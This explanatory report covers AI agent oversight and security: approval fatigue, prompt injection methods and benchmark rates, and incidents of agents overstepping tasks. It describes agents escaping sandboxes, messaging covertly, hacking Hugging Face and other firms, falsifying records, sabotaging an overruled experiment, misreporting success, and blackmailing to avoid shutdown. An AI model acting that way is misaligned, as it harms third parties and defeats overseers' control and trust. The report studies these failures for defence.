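Tomašev and colleagues recommend stricter controls on tasks that can't be undone, such as making a trade or deleting a database. Each of these actions deserves a human decision. If only irreversible actions need approval, and they make up 0.8% of the total, as in Anthropic's sample of tool calls, a job of 500 actions needs about four approvals instead of 500.

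Fewer prompts would reduce approval fatigue, the habit of clicking "yes" without reading, but would not eliminate it, since Anthropic's paid testers approved most dangerous commands even early in a session. The content of a prompt may matter as much as its frequency. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans it submits for approval. A plan describes the whole job before it starts, while a prompt often shows a single technical command. The comparison doesn't prove that people spot dangers in plans, since they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, but it suggests that they read them.

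Many users turn off permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed.

Experienced users rely more on automatic approval than new users do, but they also interrupt Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when needed. The reasons for the interruptions support only part of that interpretation. About 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. These users were paying attention, but mostly to the quality of the work. Supervising this way also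 requires someone at the screen, so it doesn't work when an agent runs unattended overnight.

Automatic checks can cover some of that time. In Anthropic's comparison of Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in which a classifier made the decisions. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work, but the result agrees with the experiment on testers. The classifier also returns control to the user if it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

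### Identity, proof of delegation and logs

A shop that receives an order from an agent needs to know whose agent it is and what that person has allowed. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes giving people and agents digital identities and linking them with signed certificates. In its example, Alice lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between a set start and end time. Her certificate names her as the owner, identifies the agent and states the permission, and nobody can forge it. A broker can check the certificate, the amount and the time before accepting a trade. The permission expires at the end time, and Alice can revoke it earlier if the agent misbehaves.

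*Overlaying Governance* extends the idea to agents that pass work to other agents. Each agent can hand over only part of the authority it received. The principal can add conditions, such as allowing the agent to act only on European data, and can limit how many times the authority can be passed on. For important actions, the system can require approval from several people.

Such a certificate proves that Alice allowed trades of a certain size, but not that she would want this particular trade. An agent hijacked through an outsider's planted instructions would still hold a valid certificate. The scheme also protects nobody if the broker does not check the certificate.

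Logs help the principal find out what happened. The most useful ones come from the bank, the email server and the scaffold, because the agent's own summary may leave out a failure. Köbis and colleagues suggest that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence of wrongdoing than delegating to a person. A scaffold can save every instruction, whereas a spoken hint to an employee leaves no trace.

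### One agent hires another

Suppose the office manager tells her agent to have the company's supplier list translated into Spanish for under $300. The agent hires a translation company's agent for $280 and sends it the spreadsheet, which also contains the suppliers' bank details. The translation company's agent passes the job to a freelance marketplace's agent for $90. To attract translators, the marketplace's agent posts the whole file on a public page.

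| Link | What the principal or company had authorised | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| The manager instructs her agent | Spending up to $300 on a translation; she did not mention the bank details | The manager, by sharing a copy without them or requiring approval before any file leaves the company |
| Her agent hires the translation company's agent | Getting the list translated; whether this included accepting terms that allow subcontracting is unclear | Her agent, by removing the bank details or asking her about the terms |
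| The translation company's agent hires the marketplace's agent | Subcontracting, under the translation company's own settings | The translation company, by keeping files with financial data in house |
| The marketplace's agent publishes the file | Advertising jobs, but not publishing customers' bank details | The marketplace, by checking files before they become public |

Under the common law, a human agent can usually appoint a subagent only in an emergency or with reason to believe that the principal consents. The manager presumably expected her agent to hire a translator. It is much less clear that she agreed to let the translator hire someone else, and she never saw the terms that allowed it. Kolt asks whether a subagent should report only to the agent that hired it or also to the human at the start of the chain. A message from the marketplace asking the manager whether it could publish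 the file would probably have prevented the leak.

The spending limit held but did not prevent the harm, and no agent refused an instruction. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" for the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking. In a long chain, each agent may pass on a request that breaks none of its rules, and a small misunderstanding at the start can do serious damage by the end. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to stop and ask when a request is permissible but looks odd in context, such as a request for bank details in a translation job. Too many questions would bring back approval fatigue, so the agents would have to be good at recognising which ones matter.

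A signed certificate might have helped if the manager had allowed her agent to hire only one other agent. The marketplace could have seen that the job had already reached that limit and turned it down. But the translation company already had the file, and its agent could send a copy without a certificate to a marketplace that didn't ask for one. Revoking the agents' authority after the leak would stop them from doing anything further, but it would not remove the copies other people had downloaded.

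The manager might not learn of the leak for some time. Her agent reports success because its trajectory shows a $280 payment and a finished translation. To trace the file to the public page, she would need logs from two other companies, and neither has an obvious reason to contact her. The easiest way to prevent the leak would have been to delete the column of bank details before she shared the spreadsheet.

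## Agents hijacked by instructions in what they read

The chain of agents published the suppliers' bank details without anyone intending harm. An outsider can cause the same kind of leak on purpose through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in an email or web page that the manager's agent will read. The outsider doesn't need to know her password.

### One stream of text

A language model receives everything as one sequence of text. Before each call, the scaffold joins the developer's standing instructions, the principal's request and whatever the tools have returned so far. It labels the parts, for example to show that a passage came from a web page, but the labels are also just text. Training makes a model likely to give the web page less authority than its principal, but nothing in the way the model works guarantees that it will.

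Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. When someone types a name into a website form, a carefully written program sends the name to the database separately from the command, so the database never runs the name as a command. A language model has no separate channels for commands and data. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, the internet security specialist Rescorla (2026) adds that programmers write explicit rules for ordinary software, which makes its behaviour largely predictable. Training shapes a model only imperfectly, so nobody can be sure how it will respond to a new input, even one very similar to its training examples. An attacker can search for inputs that make it misbehave.

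A harmless case shows the mechanism. The office manager asks her agent to summarise the morning's email.

1. The agent opens the inbox, and the scaffold adds twelve messages to what the model reads next.
2. One of them is a newsletter from a cheese shop. Its last line asks any AI assistant reading it to finish with a limerick about cheddar.
3. The model now has two requests in front of it, both in ordinary English, and it can easily satisfy both.
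4. The manager gets her summary, with a limerick at the end.

She never asked for a limerick, and the shop had no access to her account. A criminal could use the same method to ask the agent for copies of her private messages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 notes that such an attacker doesn't have to choose a victim, because one email sent to a thousand inboxes can reach every agent that summarises it.

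Agents often need to follow instructions in outside material to do their tasks, so telling them to ignore all such instructions would not work. If a manager says, "do what the accountant asks in his email", the agent has to follow the email. A coding agent has to follow the setup guide of the project it is working on. The agent must therefore judge which instructions its principal would want it to follow, and an attacker can imitate those. In one attack that Chen and colleagues tested, a forged email thread made it look as though the user had already approved sending out confidential data.

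### The confused deputy

Computer scientists knew a version of this problem long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), the programmer Norm Hardy described a company that let customers use its compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write in a protected folder, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. Customers could choose where the compiler saved its debugging output, and when one of them gave the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote the bills.

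The customer had no right to access that file, but the compiler did, and it used the company's authority to carry out the customer's request. A hijacked agent is a confused deputy in the same sense, because it has its principal's authority but follows someone else's instructions.

Hardy's remedy was to attach permissions to each request, so that the compiler would save a customer's output using only that customer's permissions. This works when a program can identify whose request it is carrying out. But an agent that has read twelve emails and an instruction from its principal has no reliable record of which of them led to its next action.

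The damage a planted instruction can do depends on what the agent can read and do. Simon Willison calls the worst combination the "lethal trifecta": private data, text that strangers can write, and a way to send information out. An ordinary email inbox provides all three. An agent with all three can collect secrets and send them to whoever planted the instruction. Without private data, there is nothing to steal. An agent that reads only its owner's files won't encounter the attacker's text, and one that can't send information out may write a bad summary but can't leak secrets. Blocking every way out is hard because opening a web address or posting a comment also sends information.

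The trifecta describes data theft. An attacker who wants to delete files or place an order needs only an agent that reads untrusted text and has a tool that can take that action.

### Early measurements

Researchers measure hijacking by giving an agent a legitimate task, inserting an instruction in the material it will read, and recording whether the agent follows the inserted instruction. In one early test that Li and colleagues cite, GPT-4 was vulnerable 24–47% of the time.

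*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) became a standard benchmark. It combines 97 tasks in simulated office, chat, travel and banking software with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. Attacks on the best-performing agents succeeded less than 25% of the time, and adding a separate detector cut this to 8%. Chen and colleagues object that AgentDojo's tools return fixed results with the malicious instruction added at the end, while real attackers can be much subtler.

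In spring 2025, Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, held a public competition to attack 22 agents in 44 scenarios, using whatever methods people could think of. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that participants made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 of them got an agent to break its rules. That is about one attempt in 30, but nearly all the agents failed in most scenarios within 10 to 100 attempts. Participants could also pose as the user, so the figures cover more than prompt injection.

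### The 2026 figures

Gray Swan has since worked with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and several developers to turn attacks from its competitions into a benchmark. The version in Anthropic's system card has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks that had worked well across several models. The attacks are designed to leak private data, destroy data, take over a system or make payments. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in a given number of attempts.

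| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

The best model from any other developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran the tests, which makes the comparison more credible than if Anthropic had run them alone, although Anthropic chose which results to publish.

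Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous cyber and biology requests were switched on and passed 23% of Fable 5.1's runs to an older model, Opus 4.8. This could have made the Claude models look better than they are, but it seems to have made little difference. Attackers succeeded in one of the 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 handled and in four of the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 handled itself.

The choice of attacks matters more. Models targeted in a competition usually do worse on the benchmark because people wrote many of its attacks for them. To keep the comparison fair, Anthropic reports only models that were not targets. The 0.1% is therefore Fable 5.1's failure rate against attacks developed on other models, and attacks developed on Fable 5.1 itself would probably succeed more often.

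Chen and colleagues' platform, DTap, tests something closer to that. It can also test cases where the user is honest but an outsider is malicious. In those tests, an automated attacker revises each attack until it works on a stand-in agent. It can plant text in several places so that each piece looks harmless alone. Agents built with Google's software did what the outsider wanted in 55.7% of cases, and even Claude Code did so in more than 25%.

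The gap between 25% and 0.1% has several likely causes. DTap tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is nearly a year older than Fable 5.1, and used more elaborate attacks. It also planted instructions in places that other tests often leave out, such as tool descriptions and skills, which are packages of instructions that users install for a particular kind of job. These attacks worked more often than text planted in emails or web pages. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents treat emails and web pages as external but tools and skills as part of themselves. Agents were also easier to hijack in Gmail, WhatsApp and calendars than in PayPal or shopping sites, where they often ignored even obvious planted instructions.

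### One attempt and two hundred

Repeated attempts can greatly increase the chance that an attack succeeds at least once. In figures for Claude Opus 4.6 that VentureBeat took from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface. By the 200th attempt, the chance that at least one had worked was 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. Fable 5.1 shows the same pattern at much lower rates, with 4.1% at 15 attempts on graphical interfaces and 0.3% in coding.

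If each attempt on Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker's overall chance of succeeding at least once would pass 78.6% on the eighth attempt and be close to 100% long before the 200th. The actual rate rises far more slowly because some scenarios are easy to attack and others are nearly impossible, a variation also seen in GPT-5's results on METR's tasks. Testers who report only the first attempt miss most of the risk from a persistent attacker, but the usual formula for repeated attempts overstates that risk.

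Which figure matters depends on how many attacks someone is likely to face. The office manager may get one malicious email a year, so she might reasonably look at the single-attempt rate. A company that criminals have singled out should look at the success rate after many attempts.

Agents that run on the same model tend to react alike, so a message that hijacks one may hijack most of them, and another may fail everywhere. If someone sends one message to 100,000 inboxes, the number of hijacked agents may therefore be far from the 100 that a 0.1% success rate per attempt would suggest. A patient attacker can test messages beforehand on their own copy of the product. The success rate over many attempts is then relevant to the manager too, even if she only ever receives one email.

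### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a free AI agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps. It spread quickly in early 2026, often with access to its owner's mail, files and passwords. Users add abilities by downloading skills from a public marketplace called ClawHub. In February, the security company Koi Security checked 2,857 of these skills and found 341 malicious ones. Most were disguised as useful tools and contained instructions to install extra software, which stole passwords and other data.

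Often the person read the instructions and installed the software, so not all of these attacks were prompt injections. But the agent reads the same text and may be able to install the software itself, so the attacker can succeed by fooling either one. Koi counted malicious skills, not victims, so its count shows how easy the marketplace was to abuse but is little evidence of how much harm resulted.

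In Chen and colleagues' simulations, text planted in skills was among the most effective, which suggests that skills were a shrewd choice. They also found that OpenClaw resisted malicious tool descriptions much better than agents built with Google's or OpenAI's software. An agent that runs all the time is also vulnerable to what Li and colleagues call memory poisoning. A planted instruction that gets into the agent's saved notes can influence sessions long after the agent has closed the original message.

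### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance*. One step of the theft went through one of Binance's AI tools.

*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) describes the theft based on Binance's own report. In June an engineer who worked on Binance's wallets, the systems that hold customers' cryptocurrency, downloaded a tampered program. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the hackers had already learned who worked on the wallet team. In September a fake recruiter persuaded a second engineer to download a malicious "assignment" onto a work computer. On October 20 the hackers used that computer to reach an internal AI tool, through which they took over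 the machines of the first engineer and a third engineer. The first engineer's machine held a credential for deploying software, which the hackers used nine days later from the third engineer's machine to start the theft.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element in the attack was the victim's AI tool. He says none of the other steps required a model: a poisoned download, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a deployment permission that was too broad. Security specialists have spent years asking what hackers could do with AI, but Segal thinks few have asked what hackers could do with the AI their victims already use.

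He is right about the novelty, but that does not make the tool the main cause. Hackers who control one engineer's computer often find other ways to reach a colleague's, and the theft also depended on the deployment credential. Binance did treat the tool as a weakness, since it rebuilt the tool and its access controls afterwards.

The accounts describe hackers who used the tool through an engineer's compromised computer. They mention no planted text, so the case is also not a known prompt injection. It still resembles Hardy's compiler, because the tool used its authority for someone who should not have had it. A filter for suspicious instructions in emails would not have stopped the hackers, but they would have had to find another route if the tool could not reach other engineers' machines.

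### What each defence costs

Developers train models to resist planted instructions by showing them many examples and rewarding them for staying on task. This training adds no overhead for the user while the agent works, and the improvement from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 on the same benchmark suggests that resistance can still increase considerably. But training only makes a model less likely to obey planted instructions, and a model that became too suspicious would also stop following the instructions in the accountant's email.

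Filters add checks around the model, such as the one Anthropic runs on tool results before the model acts on them. In Claude Code, a classifier also checks each action, though this second check adds little if the same trick fools both. Filters take computing time and sometimes interrupt legitimate work, and the Opus 4.6 figures show that their benefit can be modest against a persistent attacker.

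The easiest way to separate trusted from untrusted text is to mark the outside material and remind the model not to follow instructions in it. Chen and colleagues found that protections written into the prompt helped some agents but were not enough against sophisticated attacks. The researchers recommend controls outside the model.

Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) built a much stricter separation in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. One model sees only the principal's request and writes the whole plan as a small program. A second model reads the emails and web pages but has no tools, and can only return information such as a date or an address. Ordinary software runs the program and checks the source of each piece of information before passing it on. An instruction in the cheese shop's newsletter could still put a limerick into the summary, because the second model writes the summary,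 but it could not add a step that sends an email.

This system completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without protection. Someone also has to write the rules about which information may go where. The design suits jobs that the first model can plan without reading the outside material. It doesn't suit an instruction such as "do what the accountant asks", because the model would have to read the accountant's request to plan the steps.

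Limiting the powers an agent can combine is the bluntest defence and the easiest to understand. An agent that browses the web gets no access to the mailbox, and one that reads the mailbox can draft replies but not send them. This applies least privilege to combinations of access, so that no single agent has the whole trifecta. It is less convenient, because the manager has to pass information between agents or press "send" herself, which brings back approval fatigue.

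### Can the flaw be removed?

Rescorla argues that nobody currently knows how to prevent this kind of hijacking. He thinks a model's behaviour cannot be trusted once it has received any input from a third party, so the best practice is to assume that it will misbehave and to limit the damage it can do.

The falling success rates are the best argument for optimism, because further training might make successful attacks too rare to matter, like many other risks that people accept. But a low rate is less reassuring for attacks than for accidents, because attackers look for the weakest point. The rate of one in a thousand for the strongest model comes from attacks that other people had prepared for other models. DTap's results suggest that the rate can rise steeply when someone adapts the attack and has more places to plant it.

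Strict separation is a better answer because it does not depend on the model resisting malicious instructions. Its guarantee covers the steps an agent takes and where information goes, but not whether the information is true, so a false invoice can still lead to a payment if paying invoices was part of the plan. The agent must also settle its plan before it reads anything untrusted, which makes it more like the workflows that Anthropic distinguishes from agents.

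Much of the disagreement therefore comes from people having different agents in mind. For a narrow job, designers can already remove most of the flaw. A general assistant has to let what it reads change what it does next, and no one has shown how to let it act on the accountant's messages while reliably preventing it from acting on an impostor's. People have the same weakness, which is why a bank limits what one clerk can transfer even after training its staff to spot forged letters. Similarly, if the agent that buys the toner can spend only $200 in total, at one shop that delivers only to the office, a hijacker can do little more than make it buy the wrong toner.

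## Agents that overstep what they were asked to do

An agent can break its principal's rules without help from an outsider. The agent that split the $230 supply order between two cards did so because the $200 limit would have kept it from restocking the cupboard.

Harm that nobody requested often starts when an agent meets an obstacle, such as a missing file, a locked account or a job that can't be done. The agent tries other methods, because developers train agents to persist and long tasks require it. Eventually it finds a method that its principal would forbid. If nothing blocks that method and the agent doesn't rule it out, the agent treats it as another way to reach the goal. An agent told to free up disk space, for example, might delete the only copy of a folder.

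The longer an agent is stuck, the more likely it is to overstep what it was asked to do. If it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking a forbidden route at each step, the chance that it does so at least once is about 10% on a 100-step job, but 95% if it spends 3,000 steps on an impossible job. A real agent that has used up the permitted routes is probably more likely to try a forbidden one at the next step, so the true risk may grow faster than this.

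### Reward hacking

Training can make an agent more likely to use forbidden methods. Developers reward agents for high scores on tasks, so a flaw in the scoring can reward the wrong behaviour. Reward hacking means getting a high score, or making one easier to get, without doing the task as its designers intended. In a well-known early case, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race.

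OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software during training, which it could test but not read. The agent found a flaw in the testing setup, copied the original software into its answer and received a high reward. This reward made the model more likely to try something similar on later tasks.

An agent that looks up a test's answers on a public website has cheated, but it has harmed nobody outside the test. Reward hacking like this becomes dangerous when the agent cheats by using systems it has no permission to access.

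### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could attack software. In each task, an agent has to break into a program through a specified weakness and bring back a secret string called the flag. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber work and left out other protections that its customers' agents have.

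It relied on isolation instead. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed-off virtual computer with no direct internet access and no link to the other agents. But the sandboxes could fetch software packages from a service inside OpenAI's network, and that service could reach the internet.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from July 7. By the next day, some had found ways to leave messages for one another in the package service and to reach the internet through it. On July 10 an agent found working login credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, which users had left exposed online. Over the next three days, agents combined such credentials with previously unknown security flaws to move through Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on 41 of its servers, downloaded four private code repositories and read some internal data, according to OpenAI's August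 technical report. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* puts the total at roughly 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days.

The agents gained nothing on the test by doing this. Within hours of setting up their message board, they worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they already had the answers. But they had also read the published paper about the test and inferred that a scorer would check how they got each flag. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how to fool that scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags.

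### Ten weeks of warnings

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It locked the agents out on July 13 and disclosed the attack on July 16, without knowing whose model was behind it. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. OpenAI had missed several earlier signs, the first of them eight weeks before.

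| Date | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent in a training run was using a message board and reaching the internet | The leaders of the later security response did not learn what this meant |
| June 27 | An alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
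| July 5 | An outage led responders to agents that had taken control of the package service | They rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, and tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | They stopped the tests and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

The first message dates from May 12, when an agent in a training run left a note asking whether others had a file it needed. Agents communicated without permission for about ten weeks before OpenAI understood what they were doing. On July 19 they gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, which exposed them.

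### The four causes OpenAI named

The first cause OpenAI gives for the attack is reward hacking. It went back through the records of a training run that had contributed to the internal research model behind most of the attack. It found that attempts to search for hidden files and probe the surrounding systems had become more common as training went on, and that some had earned rewards.

The second is persistence on tasks that looked impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from those 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to find and use the board.

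ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its targets, or roughly 270 to 360 tasks, cannot be broken through the specified weakness. If this estimate is right, models must have "solved" some of these tasks in unintended ways.

The third cause is unauthorised communication. OpenAI trains some models to divide up work through an official messaging tool, and believes the habit carried over to settings where the tool was switched off. In training, an agent would leave a note for itself on a shared system, another would find it, and both could then use the system to trade answers. The research model was in training while an earlier message board existed, which may explain why its agents rebuilt one so soon after OpenAI erased the last.

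Finally, agents adopted goals from one another. One agent held off running code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions did not cover those systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation and went ahead. This resembles prompt injection, except that the instruction came from another agent, which had no more authority than the first.

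### What the independent investigators found

OpenAI let three outsiders examine the records, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files between them. About 700 took part in the attack. They were a small minority of the agents OpenAI had launched, but once the attack was under way, more than 90% of those active on the board joined it.

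The cooperation started when an agent concluded that its task was impossible and posted a note asking for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 other agents had joined. The next morning, an agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget took over the first agent's notes and began assigning work. The investigators traced the assignments of 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work that originated with this coordinator.

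Agents specialised, set up rules for pausing one another's work, and argued when they got in each other's way. Some ended their own runs early, giving up their chance of passing, so that others could learn how the scorer behaved. Nobody had designed this coordination, but it made the group more capable than its individual members because hundreds of agents could soon use what one had discovered.

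The agents also knew that the attack was outside their task. ExploitGym's instructions told them to use only the specified weakness. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that concluded hacking Hugging Face was part of the job, and several agents wrote that it was not. One reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Ethical objections rarely changed what an agent did. One agent refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher from a compromised system, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a human and none that did. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to report. An obvious reporting channel might have helped a little, although the agents that mentioned lacking one did not look for one.

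Agents deliberately falsified records in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%. The experiments were small, and the agents reasoned about fooling the automatic scorer. The investigators found only weak and infrequent signs of attempts to deceive people. That is reassuring about the agents' aims, but falsified records mislead human readers too.

The three investigators had six days on site and took no payment. The scope they agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training, so the public must rely mainly on OpenAI's account of that. The investigators had far too much material for three people to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model accounted for about 5% of the agents involved, and they could not rule out that it misled them. Their counts of messages are more reliable than their findings about motives.

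### Anthropic checks its own tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) reports three incidents in which Claude broke into real organisations' systems. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by then had not noticed the break-ins.

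In the tests, Claude was told that its task was to find a flag on a fictional target's computers and that it had no internet access. An outside company, Irregular, had built the tests, and a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the internet connection open, so Claude did not have to escape from anything to get online.

Anthropic's first search had missed some runs. In August, while gathering records for METR, the company found a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The table shows all four incidents.

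| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet analysed this case in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but carried on, usually assuming that it was part of the exercise |
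| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

In each case, a Claude model worked alone. Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate with other agents or hide evidence, and no goal beyond finding the flag.

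### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. Claude had been told that nothing around it was real, and arguably had reason to believe that. Anthropic also noted, cautiously, that only the newest of the three models then known to be involved had stopped.

By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described an operational failure and two faults in the models. Anthropic's assessment, published in September, identifies the two faults as biased reasoning, in which Claude interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic added that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

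Much of this change came from experiments. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and edited what it could see. Clearer signs that the internet was real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual pieces of evidence from the incident to fresh copies of Mythos 5 that had no task to finish. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real, which suggests that wanting to complete the exercise, or something that works like wanting, had distorted the model's judgement in the original run.

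Of the other two models, Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model continued the attack in most of the reruns, so its original decision to stop was partly luck. That removes much of the basis for the suggestion in July that newer models behave better.

Anthropic then built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the later Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models took these actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the 30% may overstate how often they would harm a real target. The result could also mean that they are quick to decide that a target isn't real, which is the mistake that caused the damage in the original incident.

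A separate experiment gives the best evidence that reward hacking can produce this kind of behaviour. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which cheating was possible. In later simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own scoring. Before this training, the model did not misbehave to the same degree. Anthropic does not claim that cheating explains the real incidents, and it found no single root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

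### Beyond security tests

The test environments made these attacks more likely, but agents have also overstepped in less extreme settings. Anthropic's September assessment mentions milder cases from the company's earlier system cards. Claude Mythos Preview searched for users' login credentials, and Claude Fable 5 found reasons to take part in price-fixing during a business test, although it had previously called the practice unethical.

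An agent can overstep without attacking any computer system. Price fixing, for example, takes no hacking skill. The harm is usually smaller than from an attack, but many more people use agents for everyday work than for security tests.

Outside the laboratory, an OpenClaw agent that called itself MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts, and a volunteer who maintains the program rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on the volunteer to pressure him into reversing the decision. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a real-world warning sign. As in the toner case, the agent treated a person's refusal as an obstacle.

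There are no good public figures on how often agents overstep what they were asked to do in ordinary use. Anthropic's comparison of Claude Code sessions with manual and automatic approval comes closest, but it covers only sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged.

### Staged experiments

Before any of these incidents, researchers had tried to provoke similar behaviour in invented situations. They use the term "agentic misalignment" when an agent pursues its own aim against its user's instructions. In experiments that Anthropic published in 2025, models from several companies blackmailed a fictional user to avoid being shut down, and others took part in corporate espionage. Anthropic later attributed the blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on survival, and said it had removed the behaviour from newer models, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats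 linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*.

A model that passes the old tests may still misbehave in new ones, so in summer 2026 Lynch and colleagues looked for other failures. In one scenario, an agent working on an experiment for an AI company has objected to it on ethical grounds, but its manager has overruled it. The researchers ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs, secretly in 11 of them. In one run, it replaced a crucial file with zeros, let the experiment run and reported success. It admitted the change only when the manager asked directly.

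Among the other 11 models, only one run out of 220 involved secret interference, but open interference was common. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 13 of its 20 runs, but told the team each time. Open interference is much less dangerous because a manager can reverse a change she knows about, though it still overrides her decision.

These numbers cannot be used to rank the models, because the researchers adjusted the scenario until it produced interesting failures, using Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 in particular. A different story might have made a different model fail. With only 20 runs, 11 cases of secret sabotage are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 34% to 74%. Gemini also wrote in 12 of its runs that the situation might be a test, so it may act differently when it does not suspect one.

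Another scenario shows how hard it is to say what an agent should do instead. GPT-5.5 works on the laptop of a startup founder who is closing his company and hiding a $35,000 payment to himself. In one run, it helped him mislead his investors and removed the payment from a spreadsheet, refusing only when he asked it to rewrite the board minutes. In another, it discovered the fraud, sent details to a lawyer and warned the investors, although he had told it to stop. A strict rule against unrequested actions would have prevented it from contacting the lawyer and investors, but not from helping the founder hide the payment.

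In the staged sabotage experiment, the agent objected to its task and worked against it, whereas in the real cases, the Hugging Face attack and the Claude incidents, the agents were trying too hard to complete their tasks. Anthropic had already described this second problem in an April 2026 risk update, reporting that Claude Mythos Preview was willing to take misaligned actions to complete tasks but did not seem to have dangerous goals of its own. So far, publicly known incidents have involved overeager agents much more often than rebellious ones. This difference matters for prevention because an agent that is only trying to finish its task has no reason to resist a clear order to stop.

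### A warning, or a badly built test?

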